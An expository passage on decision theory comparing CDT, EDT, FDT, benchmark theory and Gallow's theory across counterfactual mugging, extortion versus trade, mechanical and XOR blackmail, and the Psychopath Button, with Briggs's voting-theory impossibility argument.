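The better choice in counterfactual mugging similarly depends on the prior. Some predictors might give $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to pay Omega. If a share p of the predictors that the system might meet are of this kind and the rest are like Omega, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%, and the decision theory does not specify p.

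The builder must also decide which facts belong in the prior and which count as observations. MacAskill gives the example of an agent that expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and now knows that it prefers hummus. Surely it should not choose avocado because the prior favoured it. Demski replies that a good policy already allows for this, since it tells the agent to choose whichever filling it turns out to like. That answers the sandwich case, because what the agent does after liking hummus affects only the situations in which it likes hummus. But it doesn't settle when the prior should start. A builder who writes the program before Omega tosses the coin expects to gain $4,950 from a system that pays, while one who writes it after seeing tails expects to lose $100. Similarly, a builder who finds the dead predictor's note before writing the program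 will write one that takes Right if the builder follows CDT. A builder who follows FDT may write one that takes Left, if the predictor's model of the system included its builder.

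## Refusing extortion while accepting trade

Someone who wants an agent to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker usually also wants it to refuse blackmailers. More generally, they want it never to pay a threatener and always to accept a beneficial deal. Similar reasoning seems to support both wishes, since being known to refuse deters threats and being known to pay attracts rescuers. However, by the time the agent has to choose, a threat and an offer of rescue can give it exactly the same options and payoffs.

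### The same choice after a threat and after an offer

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, begins with an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and care only about their own money. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it. Suppose she has also put the button on a timer that only Bob's payment can stop, so there is no doubt that she would carry out the threat.

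Now suppose instead that a flood will destroy Bob's $10,000 tonight. Carol, who also has $10,000 and had nothing to do with the flood, arrives with a pump and offers to save the money. She would clear $1,000 if Bob hires her, and she will have to spend $500 to take the pump away if he doesn't. The payoffs are the same in both stories:

| | Bob ends with | Alice or Carol ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays $1,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |
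| Bob refuses | $0 | $9,500 |

The conflict follows from one structural condition, which is that a theory's verdict may depend only on the agent's options and on what each would lead to from that moment on:

1. Bob has the same options, with the same results, in both stories.
2. A theory that meets the condition therefore gives the same verdict in both.
3. So it cannot tell Bob to refuse Alice and pay Carol.

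He should pay both according to CDT, EDT and Guaranteed Payoffs, because $9,000 is more than nothing. A theory on which he should refuse both would meet the condition, but he would then lose everything to the flood.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade. Once the timer is running, Alice and Bob can save $10,500 between them, his $10,000 and her $500. Any payment below $10,000 leaves both better off than letting the button go off.

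Choosing a policy leads to different verdicts in the two stories, because it takes into account what Alice or Carol would have done if she had expected Bob to refuse. Alice makes money only from people who pay, so if she can predict that Bob will refuse, she leaves the button alone. Carol would stay at home if she expected a refusal, but the flood would still come.

| Bob's policy | Bob ends with, if Alice is considering a threat | Bob ends with, if a flood is coming |
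|---|---|---|
| Pay | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 |

An updateless agent therefore refuses Alice and pays Carol. FDT gives the same verdicts, as long as Alice's prediction depends on Bob's decision procedure. The argument for judging by policies also supports paying the driver, and it has the same drawback in both cases. If Alice does start the timer and Bob sticks to his policy, he loses $10,000 that he could have saved by paying $1,000.

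### When refusing does not deter

Some threateners are stubborn, or bad at predicting, or want to make an example of someone. Suppose that a share q of potential threateners carry on whatever they predict, while the rest threaten only people who would pay. The average costs to Bob are:

Refuse: q × $10,000

Pay: $1,000

Refusing is better only if q is below 10%. The calculation assumes that Bob meets one potential threatener, who always threatens him if he would pay. It also assumes that paying always stops the harm, that she always carries out a threat he refuses, and that nobody else learns what he did. Finally, q must be the share among all potential threateners, judged before any threat is made, because the share among those who actually threaten a known refuser is 100%.

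In general, refusing is better when q is less than the demand divided by the harm. A threatener can therefore make paying the better policy by asking for less. If Alice demanded only $100, Bob should refuse only if q were below 1%. But paying can cost more than the demand because it encourages other people to make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives this as a possible reason for the common intuition that one should not give in. If Alice demanded $1,000 and paying her would bring two more demands of the same size, while refusing would still leave Bob with just one potential threatener, the threshold would rise to 30%.

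Soares and Fallenstein's mechanical blackmail is one such case, and the usual theories disagree about it. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects to be paid. The agent then receives her blackmail letter.

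CDT and EDT recommend paying, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents following either theory would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer doesn't blackmail an agent whose decision procedure would refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares then allow the blackmailer to make mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands. FDT therefore still recommends refusing, even to an agent who is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only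 $110.) So FDT does not recommend refusing all blackmail, and its verdict here changes between two error rates that no real victim could tell apart.

### A demand with no threat behind it

In XOR blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein, nobody threatens to do anything. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and considers sending her a letter that asks for $1,000. The predictor sends it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

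- there are no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- there are termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The recipient learns all this from the letter. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) An agent following EDT reasons that, given the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and refusing would mean she has them. She therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't remove any termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because on its account a different decision would change whether the letter arrives but not whether the house is infested.

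*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT, gives the sums. If p is the probability of termites, the two options are worth:

Pay: −$1,001,000 × p − $1,000 × (1 − p)

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × p

Paying is worse by an average of $1,000 × (1 − p), so refusing is better unless termites are certain. A flat $1,000 would slightly overstate the difference, because an agent who would pay never gets the letter if she has termites, and so pays nothing in that case.

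The case is harder for EDT than the smoking lesion, because the tickle defence does not help. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following EDT pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows that she will pay. She refuses only if she is certain that she will refuse, because she then cannot work out what paying would indicate. Anyone who knows that she follows EDT can keep taking her money by sending her carefully chosen good news.

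A defender of EDT can reply that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is true only because the predictor writes to refusers when they have termites and to payers when they don't. Among everyone who hears the rumour, refusers do better. The same dispute over whom to count arises in Parfit's hitchhiker.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
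|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail, error rate 0.09% | pay | pay | refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail, error rate 0.11% | pay | pay | pay |
| Carol's pump | pay | pay | pay |

People who want an agent to "refuse blackmail" could therefore be asking for several different things. If they want it not to pay just because paying would be good news, CDT is enough. If they want it to refuse whenever being known to refuse would prevent enough threats, they need FDT or something like it. If they want it never to pay a threatener, none of the three theories is enough. A designer could add a rule against paying, but the agent would then lose more on average wherever too many threateners ignore the rule.

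### When both sides commit

So far only Bob has chosen a policy, but Alice can choose one too. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes threats hard to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, lists four ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear (or actually be) irrational. An agent following CDT needs a device like these, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost it $500 and gain it nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people might safely ignore threats from a CDT agent that cannot bind itself, although the same agent would give in to credible threats from others.

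Suppose that Alice can bind herself to threaten Bob whatever he would do, or can threaten only if he would pay. Bob can refuse all threats, or he can pay threateners who have bound themselves in this way and refuse the rest. Each cell gives the change in Alice's wealth and then in Bob's:

| | Bob refuses all threats | Bob pays only threateners who are bound |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only if Bob would pay | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
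| Alice binds herself to threaten | −$500, −$10,000 | +$1,000, −$1,000 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. In one of the two equilibria here, Bob refuses all threats and Alice makes none. In the other, Alice binds herself and Bob pays. If Alice's policy is already fixed, Bob never does better by refusing all threats than by following his other policy, and he does far worse if she is bound. Refusing all threats helps him only if Alice chooses her policy in response to his.

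Refusing all threats is therefore the best policy for a target whom threateners study before they commit themselves, but not for one who faces a threatener already committed. The advice to make whatever commitment would be best is also dangerous if both sides follow it. If Alice thinks Bob will refuse everything with probability r, she gains (1 − r) × $1,000 − r × $500 on average by committing herself, which is positive when r is below two thirds. If she expects him to give way and he expects her to be deterred, both commit and the button is pressed.

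Better prediction doesn't determine whether extortion succeeds. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code. Alice may foresee that Bob will refuse and decide not to threaten him, but Bob may just as plausibly foresee that Alice is committed to her threat and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution, although people have written programs for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperate with one another and cannot be exploited. Predicting better than one's opponent may even be a disadvantage. If an AI system can predict people perfectly but they cannot read it, people can make commitments that the system is sure to notice, while its own commitments may go unnoticed.

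Committing can backfire even if the players can only promise to pay money. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies an informed adviser and a client who acts on the advice. Before the adviser learns the facts, either can promise payments that depend on those facts and on what the client does. If both make promises simultaneously, the game can have equilibria that are worse overall than every equilibrium without promises.

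One argument against making threats considers an agent that does not know whether it will be Alice or Bob. If the two are equally likely, a successful threat gains the agent ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $0 on average, and a failed threat costs the two sides $10,500 between them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might therefore never use extortion, even after learning that it is in Alice's position. However, the agent must believe that other agents' decisions are strongly correlated with its own, because otherwise refraining from threats would not protect it from receiving them.

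Bob could also threaten to retaliate. In the essay's example, he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it when she presses hers, she would lose $2,500 if he refused, instead of $500. Binding herself is then worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about 29%. But Bob's warning is itself a threat, and it won't influence Alice if she refuses all threats. He needs other people to resist extortion but still give in to threats of retaliation, which requires a way to tell the two apart.

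### Definitions of extortion

*Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion as threatening that, unless someone hands something over, they will be made worse off than they would be by default. A trade makes both sides better off than the default. The essay suggests that the default might be what an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. Alice would then leave her button alone, because pressing it costs her money, and Carol would stay at home. The essay describes the notion as vague. By this definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if a pure egoist would not have helped.

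The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed defining extortion as a case where the target is better off if others know that it will not pay, and trade as one where it is better off if they know that it will. Choosing a policy involves the same comparison, so an updateless agent that uses this definition will refuse extortion almost automatically. The definition also covers XOR blackmail, in which nobody makes a threat, because an agent known to pay loses money.

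Courts have to draw a similar line when someone agrees to something under threat of an otherwise lawful act. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that such a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have happened if no threat had been possible. If the act would have happened anyway, warning the other side gives both a chance to agree on something better. Elhauge applies this to a US Supreme Court ruling on Medicaid, the public health programme. Congress had threatened to end existing Medicaid funding in states that refused to expand the programme, though it did not want to end that funding for its own sake. The court struck down this threat but let Congress withhold the new money meant for the expansion.

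A contrived threat may still be credible. Alice's timer guarantees that the button will go off, but her threat is contrived because she would not have set the timer if she couldn't make threats. Elhauge contrasts this test with the economist Thomas Schelling's definition of a warning, which depends on whether the threatener, immediately before speaking, would already have had reason to act. By that definition, someone who first gives themselves a reason to carry out the harm is only giving a warning.

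One case for comparing the three definitions is a neighbour who plays the drums every night and offers to stop for $100 a month. All three count the offer as trade if he loves drumming and would play anyway, and as extortion if he hates drumming and bought the drums to be paid to stop. But the target may not know which it is, and so may not know which policy to apply.

Suppose instead that he loves drumming but moved to this street because its residents are known to pay. This is extortion by Christiano's test, because the residents would be better off if he had expected them to refuse. It is also extortion by Elhauge's test, because he would not be drumming there if he couldn't ask for money. But if the default is what he would do now for his own enjoyment, the offer is a trade.

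The residents may also have a moral claim to quiet. On the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, whether an offer is a threat depends on what people ought to do as well as what they would do, so even the offer from a neighbour who would have drummed anyway can count as a threat. Elhauge objects that refusing to enforce the agreement would leave the residents with the noise.

The ultimatum game is harder for all three definitions. A proposer offers a responder part of $100. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers $10 and the responder insists on $50. Few people would call this extortion by the responder, but by the default definition it is, because a responder who cared only about money would accept the $10, and this one threatens to give it up to cost the proposer $90.

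Christiano's test counts both sides as extortionists. The responder would be better off if known to refuse $10, provided the proposer would then offer $50. But the proposer would be better off if known to refuse a demand for $50, provided the responder would then take $10. Elhauge acknowledges that the same difficulty arises when a buyer and seller are worth more to each other than to anyone else, such as a firm and an employee with skills that only that firm can use. Any price above the seller's minimum involves a contrived threat by the seller, and any price below the buyer's maximum involves one by the buyer. The test doesn't favor either side, and the law enforces these agreements because both sides gain.

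Yudkowsky has suggested that the responder accept unfair offers only some of the time. If $50 is fair, the responder can accept an offer of $10 with probability just below 5/9. The proposer, who would keep $90, then expects slightly less than $50 and has no reason to make the offer. This avoids rejecting every unfair offer, but the responder must know what is fair to calculate the probability, and none of the definitions specifies what is fair.

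An agent that always accepts a beneficial deal has the same problem. If Carol knows that Bob will accept any price that leaves him better off than the flood would, she can charge him $9,999. If she would do the job for $200 rather than go home, Bob does better by being known to refuse $1,000. Elhauge discusses a rescue of this kind that the US Supreme Court considered in 1856. Three whaling ships had found a fourth stranded in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil very cheaply. The court refused to enforce the sale, partly because the rescuers would still have made a good profit at the ordinary rate for salvage. Their threat to leave the oil behind was contrived, since they would gladly have taken it at that rate. But Elhauge stresses that this reasoning depends on having a known price for comparison. Without one, an agent dealing with a rescuer has to decide for itself how much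 of the gain to insist on.

### Extortion by promising a reward

The threatened act can be a reward instead of a punishment. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extortioner who demands a fee from a player and promises, if the player doesn't pay, to reward someone for making a particular move. The reward may go to the player's opponent or even to the player.

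*Game Manipulators* (2023) gives an example with one player called Row and another called Column. An outsider tells Row to pay 3 euros, or else the outsider will give Row 2 euros whenever Row plays Top. The following payoffs, with Row's first, illustrate how an offer of free money can do harm:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 4, 8 | 9, 3 |
| Row plays Bottom | 5, 2 | 10, 10 |

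Without the outsider, Bottom is better for Row whatever Column does, so Column plays Right and each gets 10. The promise adds 2 to Row's payoffs from Top, which makes Top better whatever Column does. Column foresees this and plays Left, so Row gets 4 + 2 = 6. Row therefore prefers to pay the 3 euros and keep 7, and the outsider makes a profit without giving anyone anything.

Ramírez and colleagues work out when this succeeds in two-player games that originally have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The promised reward must be large enough to create a new equilibrium and remove the old one, which takes more than 1 euro in this example. The fee must be less than the extorted player's loss from the change, which is 10 − 6 = 4 euros here. The promise must also be binding, because once Row has refused, the outsider would prefer to keep the money. Ramírez and colleagues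 point out that software agents can already bind themselves through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make payments automatically.

All three definitions count this as extortion, although a rule against giving in to threatened punishments would not cover it. Row can defend against it if Column can predict Row's policy. If Row's policy is to refuse the fee and play Bottom despite the reward, Column will expect this and play Right, leaving Row with the original 10. But once Column has played Right, Row gives up a guaranteed euro by playing Bottom, because Top with the reward pays 11.

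## The Psychopath Button and a theorem from voting theory

When critics say that an agent should take one box or pay the driver, causal decision theorists can reply that such cases reward irrational people. That reply is less convincing for the Psychopath Button, which Andy Egan published in 2007, because some philosophers who firmly support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also think that CDT gets this case wrong.

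Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is also nearly certain that only a psychopath would press such a button. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, which circulated for some years before its publication in 2013, puts numbers on the story:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
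|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

CDT uses the probability p that Paul now gives to being a psychopath. Pressing is worth

−90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 100p

and not pressing is worth nothing, so CDT recommends pressing if p is below 10%. EDT applies the same threshold to a different probability, that of being a psychopath given that he presses. Suppose that Paul thinks he is 5% likely to be a psychopath, but 95% likely if he presses. Then pressing is worth 5 according to CDT and −85 according to EDT. Egan and Wedgwood find it clear that he shouldn't press, because by pressing he would learn that he was almost certainly killing himself.

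Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, begins by noting that CDT seems right and EDT wrong about cases like the smoking lesion, while the reverse seems true of the Psychopath Button.

In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb-type cases don't refute CDT, then Egan's cases, including the button, don't either. But the cases differ in what the evidence bears on. Smoking is worth the same $1,000 with or without the lesion, so evidence of the lesion has no bearing on what smoking achieves, whereas whether Paul is a psychopath determines whether pressing the button kills him. One can therefore consistently ignore evidence of the lesion when deciding whether to smoke and still consider evidence of psychopathy when deciding whether to press the button.

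### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood designed benchmark theory to give both verdicts. Its starting point is a remark of Gandalf's in *The Lord of the Rings*, that we have to decide only what to do with the time we are given. An agent can't choose which state of the world it is in. Wedgwood concludes that it should ignore whether the state is a good one, and consider only how its options compare within that state. The score of an option a is

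W(a) = Σ P(s | a) · [u(a, s) − b(s)], summed over the states s

where the benchmark b(s) is the average utility of all the available options in state s. The probabilities are the ones that EDT uses, but subtracting the benchmark removes any credit for being in a good state.

In the smoking lesion, the $1,000 advantage of smoking becomes a score of +$500 for smoking and −$500 for abstaining, so the agent should smoke. For the button, take Wedgwood's simplest version, in which pressing would make Paul certain that he is a psychopath and refraining would make him certain that he isn't. The benchmark is −45 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't:

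Press: −90 − (−45) = −45

Don't press: 0 − 5 = −5

Paul should not press, so the two verdicts are compatible.

Some of the theory's other verdicts are less attractive. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz raises the value of killing the psychopaths when Paul isn't one of them from 10 to 100. Refraining now scores −50 and pressing still scores −45, so the theory recommends pressing, even though pressing is as certain to kill Paul as before. Wedgwood himself describes a predictor who fills two boxes and lets the agent take one. If she predicted Left, she put $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If she predicted Right, she put $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right. Benchmark theory recommends Left, because someone who takes Left misses out on only $20 and someone who takes Right misses out on $500. But people who take Right nearly always leave with $500, and those who take Left with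 $100. Wedgwood accepts this verdict and reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not.

A more serious problem appears when there are three options. Schwarz gives Paul a third one, X, which is worse than the other two whether or not he is a psychopath, and which would tell him nothing about that:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |
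| X | −210 | −10 |
| Benchmark | −100 | 0 |

Pressing now scores −90 + 100 = 10 and refraining scores 0, so according to the theory, Paul should press the button because he could have done something even worse.

Wedgwood's remedy is to leave "insane" options out of the average, such as those that are worse than some alternative in every state. Schwarz answers with a case where benchmark theory itself recommends such an option. The agent and a duplicate each press a red button, a green button or neither, and the agent is confident that they will do the same:

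| | Duplicate presses red | Duplicate presses green | Duplicate presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The scores are −35 for red, −30 for green and −40 for neither. The theory therefore recommends green, although pressing neither button is certain to turn out better than pressing green. Wedgwood could exclude green in advance, but Schwarz asks why that is legitimate if the theory's own principles rank green first. Schwarz also reports Briggs's point that X need not be worse in every state to cause this problem. Even if X is the best option in some added state of negligible probability, it still seems that X should make no difference to whether Paul presses.

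### Future selves as voters

Briggs thinks there is a reason all three theories have counterexamples. On Briggs's account, a decision rule works like a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option the agent could choose. These selves share the agent's utilities but have different beliefs, because each knows what it chose. For example, the Paul who presses the button thinks he is a psychopath, while the Paul who refrains thinks he isn't.

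Let U_b(a) be how good option a looks to the self that chose b:

U_b(a) = Σ P(s | b) · u(a, s), summed over the states s

To the Paul who presses, pressing is worth −90 and refraining 0. To the Paul who refrains, pressing would have been worth 10 and refraining is worth 0. Each of them wishes he had done the other thing. Rewriting the three theories in this notation shows how they count the votes:

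| Theory | Score of option a | How the selves vote |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | U_a(a) | Each rates only its own option |
| Benchmark theory | U_a(a) minus the average of U_a(b) over all options b | Each rates its own option against the average |
| CDT | Σ P(b) · U_b(a), summed over the options b | Each rates every option, and its vote has a weight equal to the probability that the agent will become it |

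### A contradiction with three options

Briggs proposes two criteria for an adequate theory and proves that no theory can meet both. A short argument in the same spirit, which does not follow Briggs's own formulation, shows how such a conflict can arise. It assumes that a theory ranks the options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and it requires two things:

- **Agreement.** If every future self prefers one option to another, the theory ranks the first above the second.
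- **No outsiders.** If two problems differ only in the views of a self that would choose neither X nor Y, the theory ranks X and Y the same way in both.

The second condition, the structural one, is included because a choice between X and Y should not depend on what the agent would believe after doing neither.

Now suppose that an infallible predictor has set the payoffs, in dollars, according to which of three options she expects:

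| | Predicted X | Predicted Y | Predicted Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each self is certain of one column. The self that chose X ranks the options Z, X, Y; the self that chose Y ranks them X, Y, Z; and the self that chose Z ranks them Y, Z, X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the same three rankings to show how majority voting can go round in a circle. The proof has four steps:

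1. The selves that chose X and Y both prefer X to Y. Only the self that chose Z disagrees. Change the last column so that X pays 2 and Y pays 0. Now all three prefer X to Y, so by Agreement X ranks above Y.
2. The change affected only the views of the self that chose Z. By No outsiders, X ranks above Y in the original problem too.
3. The selves that chose Y and Z both prefer Y to Z. Swapping the payoffs of Y and Z in the first column wins over the remaining self, so Y ranks above Z by the same reasoning.
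4. The selves that chose Z and X both prefer Z to X. Swapping the payoffs of Z and X in the middle column shows that Z ranks above X.

So X ranks above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which no ranking allows.

EDT satisfies No outsiders, since it compares X and Y only by what the selves that chose them think. It fails Agreement in the smoking lesion, where both selves would rather smoke. Benchmark theory also fails Agreement, because all three selves in Schwarz's button case prefer pressing neither to pressing green. CDT satisfies Agreement, because an option that every self rates higher also has the higher weighted average. But it fails No outsiders. If the agent considers itself equally likely to choose each of the three options, the options tie at $1 each in the original table. After the change to the last column, X is worth $1.67 and Y $0.33.

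The problem does not arise with only two options, because there are no outsiders. The argument does not rule out a theory that recommends both smoking and refusing to press, but it shows that any such theory must have some other defect when there are three options.

The argument matters less to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. Both selves in that problem rate taking two boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, so one-boxers have already rejected Agreement. A one-boxer can object that these ratings already assume CDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares do about dominance. One reader in an online discussion of Briggs's paper gave up on it because it ignored the decision theories that FDT developed from. FDT also recommends one box, so it fails Agreement too.

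### Whether strength of preference helps

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility theorem about voting, concerns procedures for turning people's preferences over some alternatives into one collective ranking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Arrow's voters only rank the alternatives. If they also rate how strongly they prefer one to another, on a common scale, adding up their ratings meets the usual conditions. In the online discussion, one reader therefore wondered whether Briggs's paradox would disappear too, since an agent's utilities measure strength of preference. Another replied that it would not, because the proof uses only the order of preferences but also applies to theories that use more than the order.

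The argument above supports the second reader. In each step, the two selves whose options are being compared keep exactly the same ratings, including the dollar amounts. The contradiction follows however a theory uses those ratings. Adding up the ratings of all three selves avoids it only by counting the third self's ratings, which No outsiders forbids. The case differs from an election, where all the voters exist whoever wins, because at most one of these selves will ever exist.

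This makes No outsiders the condition to examine, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Every option in the table pays $1 if the predictor is right, so a three-way tie seems obvious. A causal decision theorist can add that an undecided agent should allow that the predictor may have expected Z. But if the agent rules out Z and is certain that the predictor foresaw this, X pays $1 more than Y in both remaining columns, so calling them equal would be strange. The same is true of the other two pairs. Anyone who accepts the tie has to say that ruling out one option can make one of the remaining two better than the other, even though the option ruled out was no better than either.

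Some readers instead objected to giving future selves a vote. Briggs takes the idea from a slogan of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen." One reader replied that this would justify taking a drug that makes people glad they took it. Another pointed out that Briggs considers cases where the choice changes the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The first reader conceded this, but thought the smoking lesion involves much the same mistake, with pleasant beliefs in place of pleasant desires. That is a fair criticism of EDT, under which an option wins because the self that chose it has had good news. It doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't depend on anyone having a right to vote. One can replace each self with the probabilities the agent would have after making a certain choice, and the steps are the same.

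The same reader complained that the result cannot distinguish CDT from "evil-CDT", which always picks the option that CDT ranks last. The reply was that Briggs proposes necessary conditions for an adequate theory, so two theories can both fail them without being equally bad. In the version above, evil-CDT is worse because it fails Agreement as well as No outsiders.

### When the selves agree

Briggs thinks that conflicts of this kind are rare, and relies on the tickle defence to show it. Let t be what an agent notices about its own desires, beliefs and leanings before it decides. In most situations t already tells the agent whatever its choice would reveal about the state of the world, so that

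P(s | a, t) = P(s | t) for every option a

All the future selves then have the same beliefs and assign the same value U(a) to any given option a. EDT gives the option a score of U(a). CDT takes a weighted average of identical numbers, which is also U(a), and benchmark theory subtracts the same amount from every option's score. All three theories therefore rank the options the same way.

The defence does not always imply that Paul should refrain. If he feels an urge to press that only psychopaths feel, he has evidence that he is a psychopath before he presses, and all three theories imply that he should not press. If he instead finds that his motives are ordinary, and is sure that pressing would not change his mind about that, all three imply that he should press.

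Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, gives three reasons why the defence can fail. People may not know their own beliefs and desires. They may know them but not know how they will lead to a choice, so the choice still gives them news. And we must be able to use a theory to judge people who don't follow it. Someone who acts without thinking has noticed no tickle, and EDT still implies that it is rational for that person to take one box. These reasons limit when the selves agree, so they don't affect Briggs's claim about most ordinary decisions.

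### Whether CDT really says to press

James Joyce defended CDT in 2012 by arguing, in effect, that Egan's agent stops deliberating too early. Joyce holds that an agent should use all its evidence, including what it learns from its own deliberation. Suppose Paul starts 5% confident that he will press, and so 5% confident that he is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 5, so he leans towards it. But as he becomes more confident that he will press, he also becomes more confident that he is a psychopath. At 20%, pressing is worth −10, so he leans away from it. He settles at 10%, where pressing and refraining are both worth 0. Schwarz agrees that CDT does not tell a rational agent to press, and thinks Paul should end up undecided and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

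This answers the charge that CDT leads Paul to his death, but it doesn't deliver the verdict people wanted, which was that pressing is wrong. The revised theory implies only that pressing is no better than refraining. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, raises this objection about lopsided cases like this one, where only one option seems permissible. Podgorski also doubts that the theory still answers the question of what to do, because deliberation ends in a degree of confidence about what one will do, and Paul has to do something. Joyce can reply that a decision just is a self-fulfilling belief about one's own action, but the defence of CDT then depends on a disputed account of deciding.

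Other replies also depend on what exactly the agent chooses or believes. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if one view of what an agent's options are is combined with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions. *Egan and Agents* instead starts from EDT and proposes a test for when EDT would mislead the agent. Newcomb cases fail this test, and in those cases the paper replaces the agent's conditional probabilities with fictitious ones that are equal for every option.

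### Gallow's theory

Gallow wants to keep both original verdicts and thinks that CDT and EDT make opposite mistakes about news. An act can be evidence of how good things already are, and Gallow agrees with CDT that the agent should ignore this. It can also be evidence of how much good the act itself will do, which CDT wrongly ignores as well. Gallow compares two options by the second kind of news only:

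N(a, b) = [U_a(a) − U_a(b)] − [U_b(b) − U_b(a)]

The first bracket is how much better a looks than b to someone who has chosen a, and the second is how much better b looks than a to someone who has chosen b. If N(a, b) is positive, the agent has reason to prefer a. For Paul, N(press, don't press) is −90 − (−10) = −80, so he should not press. In Newcomb's problem, N(two boxes, one box) is $1,000 − (−$1,000) = $2,000, which favors taking two boxes.

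With two options, this is equivalent to benchmark theory. With more, Gallow still compares them in pairs, so adding Schwarz's option X no longer makes pressing better than refraining. But pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, as they do in one of Gallow's cases. You choose one of three boxes, P, Q and R, after a predictor has predicted your choice. She is right 80% of the time, and when she is wrong she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two boxes. If she predicted P, she put $50 in R; if she predicted Q, $150 in P; and if she predicted R, $100 in Q. She left the other boxes empty.

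| | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the self that chose P | $15 | $10 | $40 |
| To the self that chose Q | $120 | $10 | $5 |
| To the self that chose R | $15 | $80 | $5 |

P beats Q by 5 + 110 = 115, Q beats R by 5 + 75 = 80, and R beats P by 25 − 10 = 15. The philosopher David Barnett would keep all three preferences, which means giving up the assumption that a theory ranks the options. Gallow considers such cyclic preferences irrational. He accepts preferences from strongest to weakest, discarding any that would complete a cycle. Here he discards the preference for R over P, so the agent should take P. Gallow adapted this method from a voting rule devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. Podgorski's theory also compares options in pairs, but chooses between them by their overall results, as in a tournament.

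Gallow's advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each option. Adding a copy of an existing option doesn't change the advice either, and an option that wins every pairwise comparison also wins overall. The theory gives up No outsiders to get these properties, since P ranks above R only because of how each compares with Q. It also fails Agreement, because, as Gallow acknowledges, in unusual cases it ranks first an option that is worse than some alternative in every state. Gallow considers this a virtue, because such an option sometimes seems the rational choice. But the theory also shares benchmark theory's verdict on Schwarz's two-option variant. If killing the psychopaths is worth 100 to a Paul who isn't one, N(press, don't press) is −90 + 100 = 10, so by this theory he should press a button that he is certain will kill him.

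## Death in Damascus and the price of stable advice

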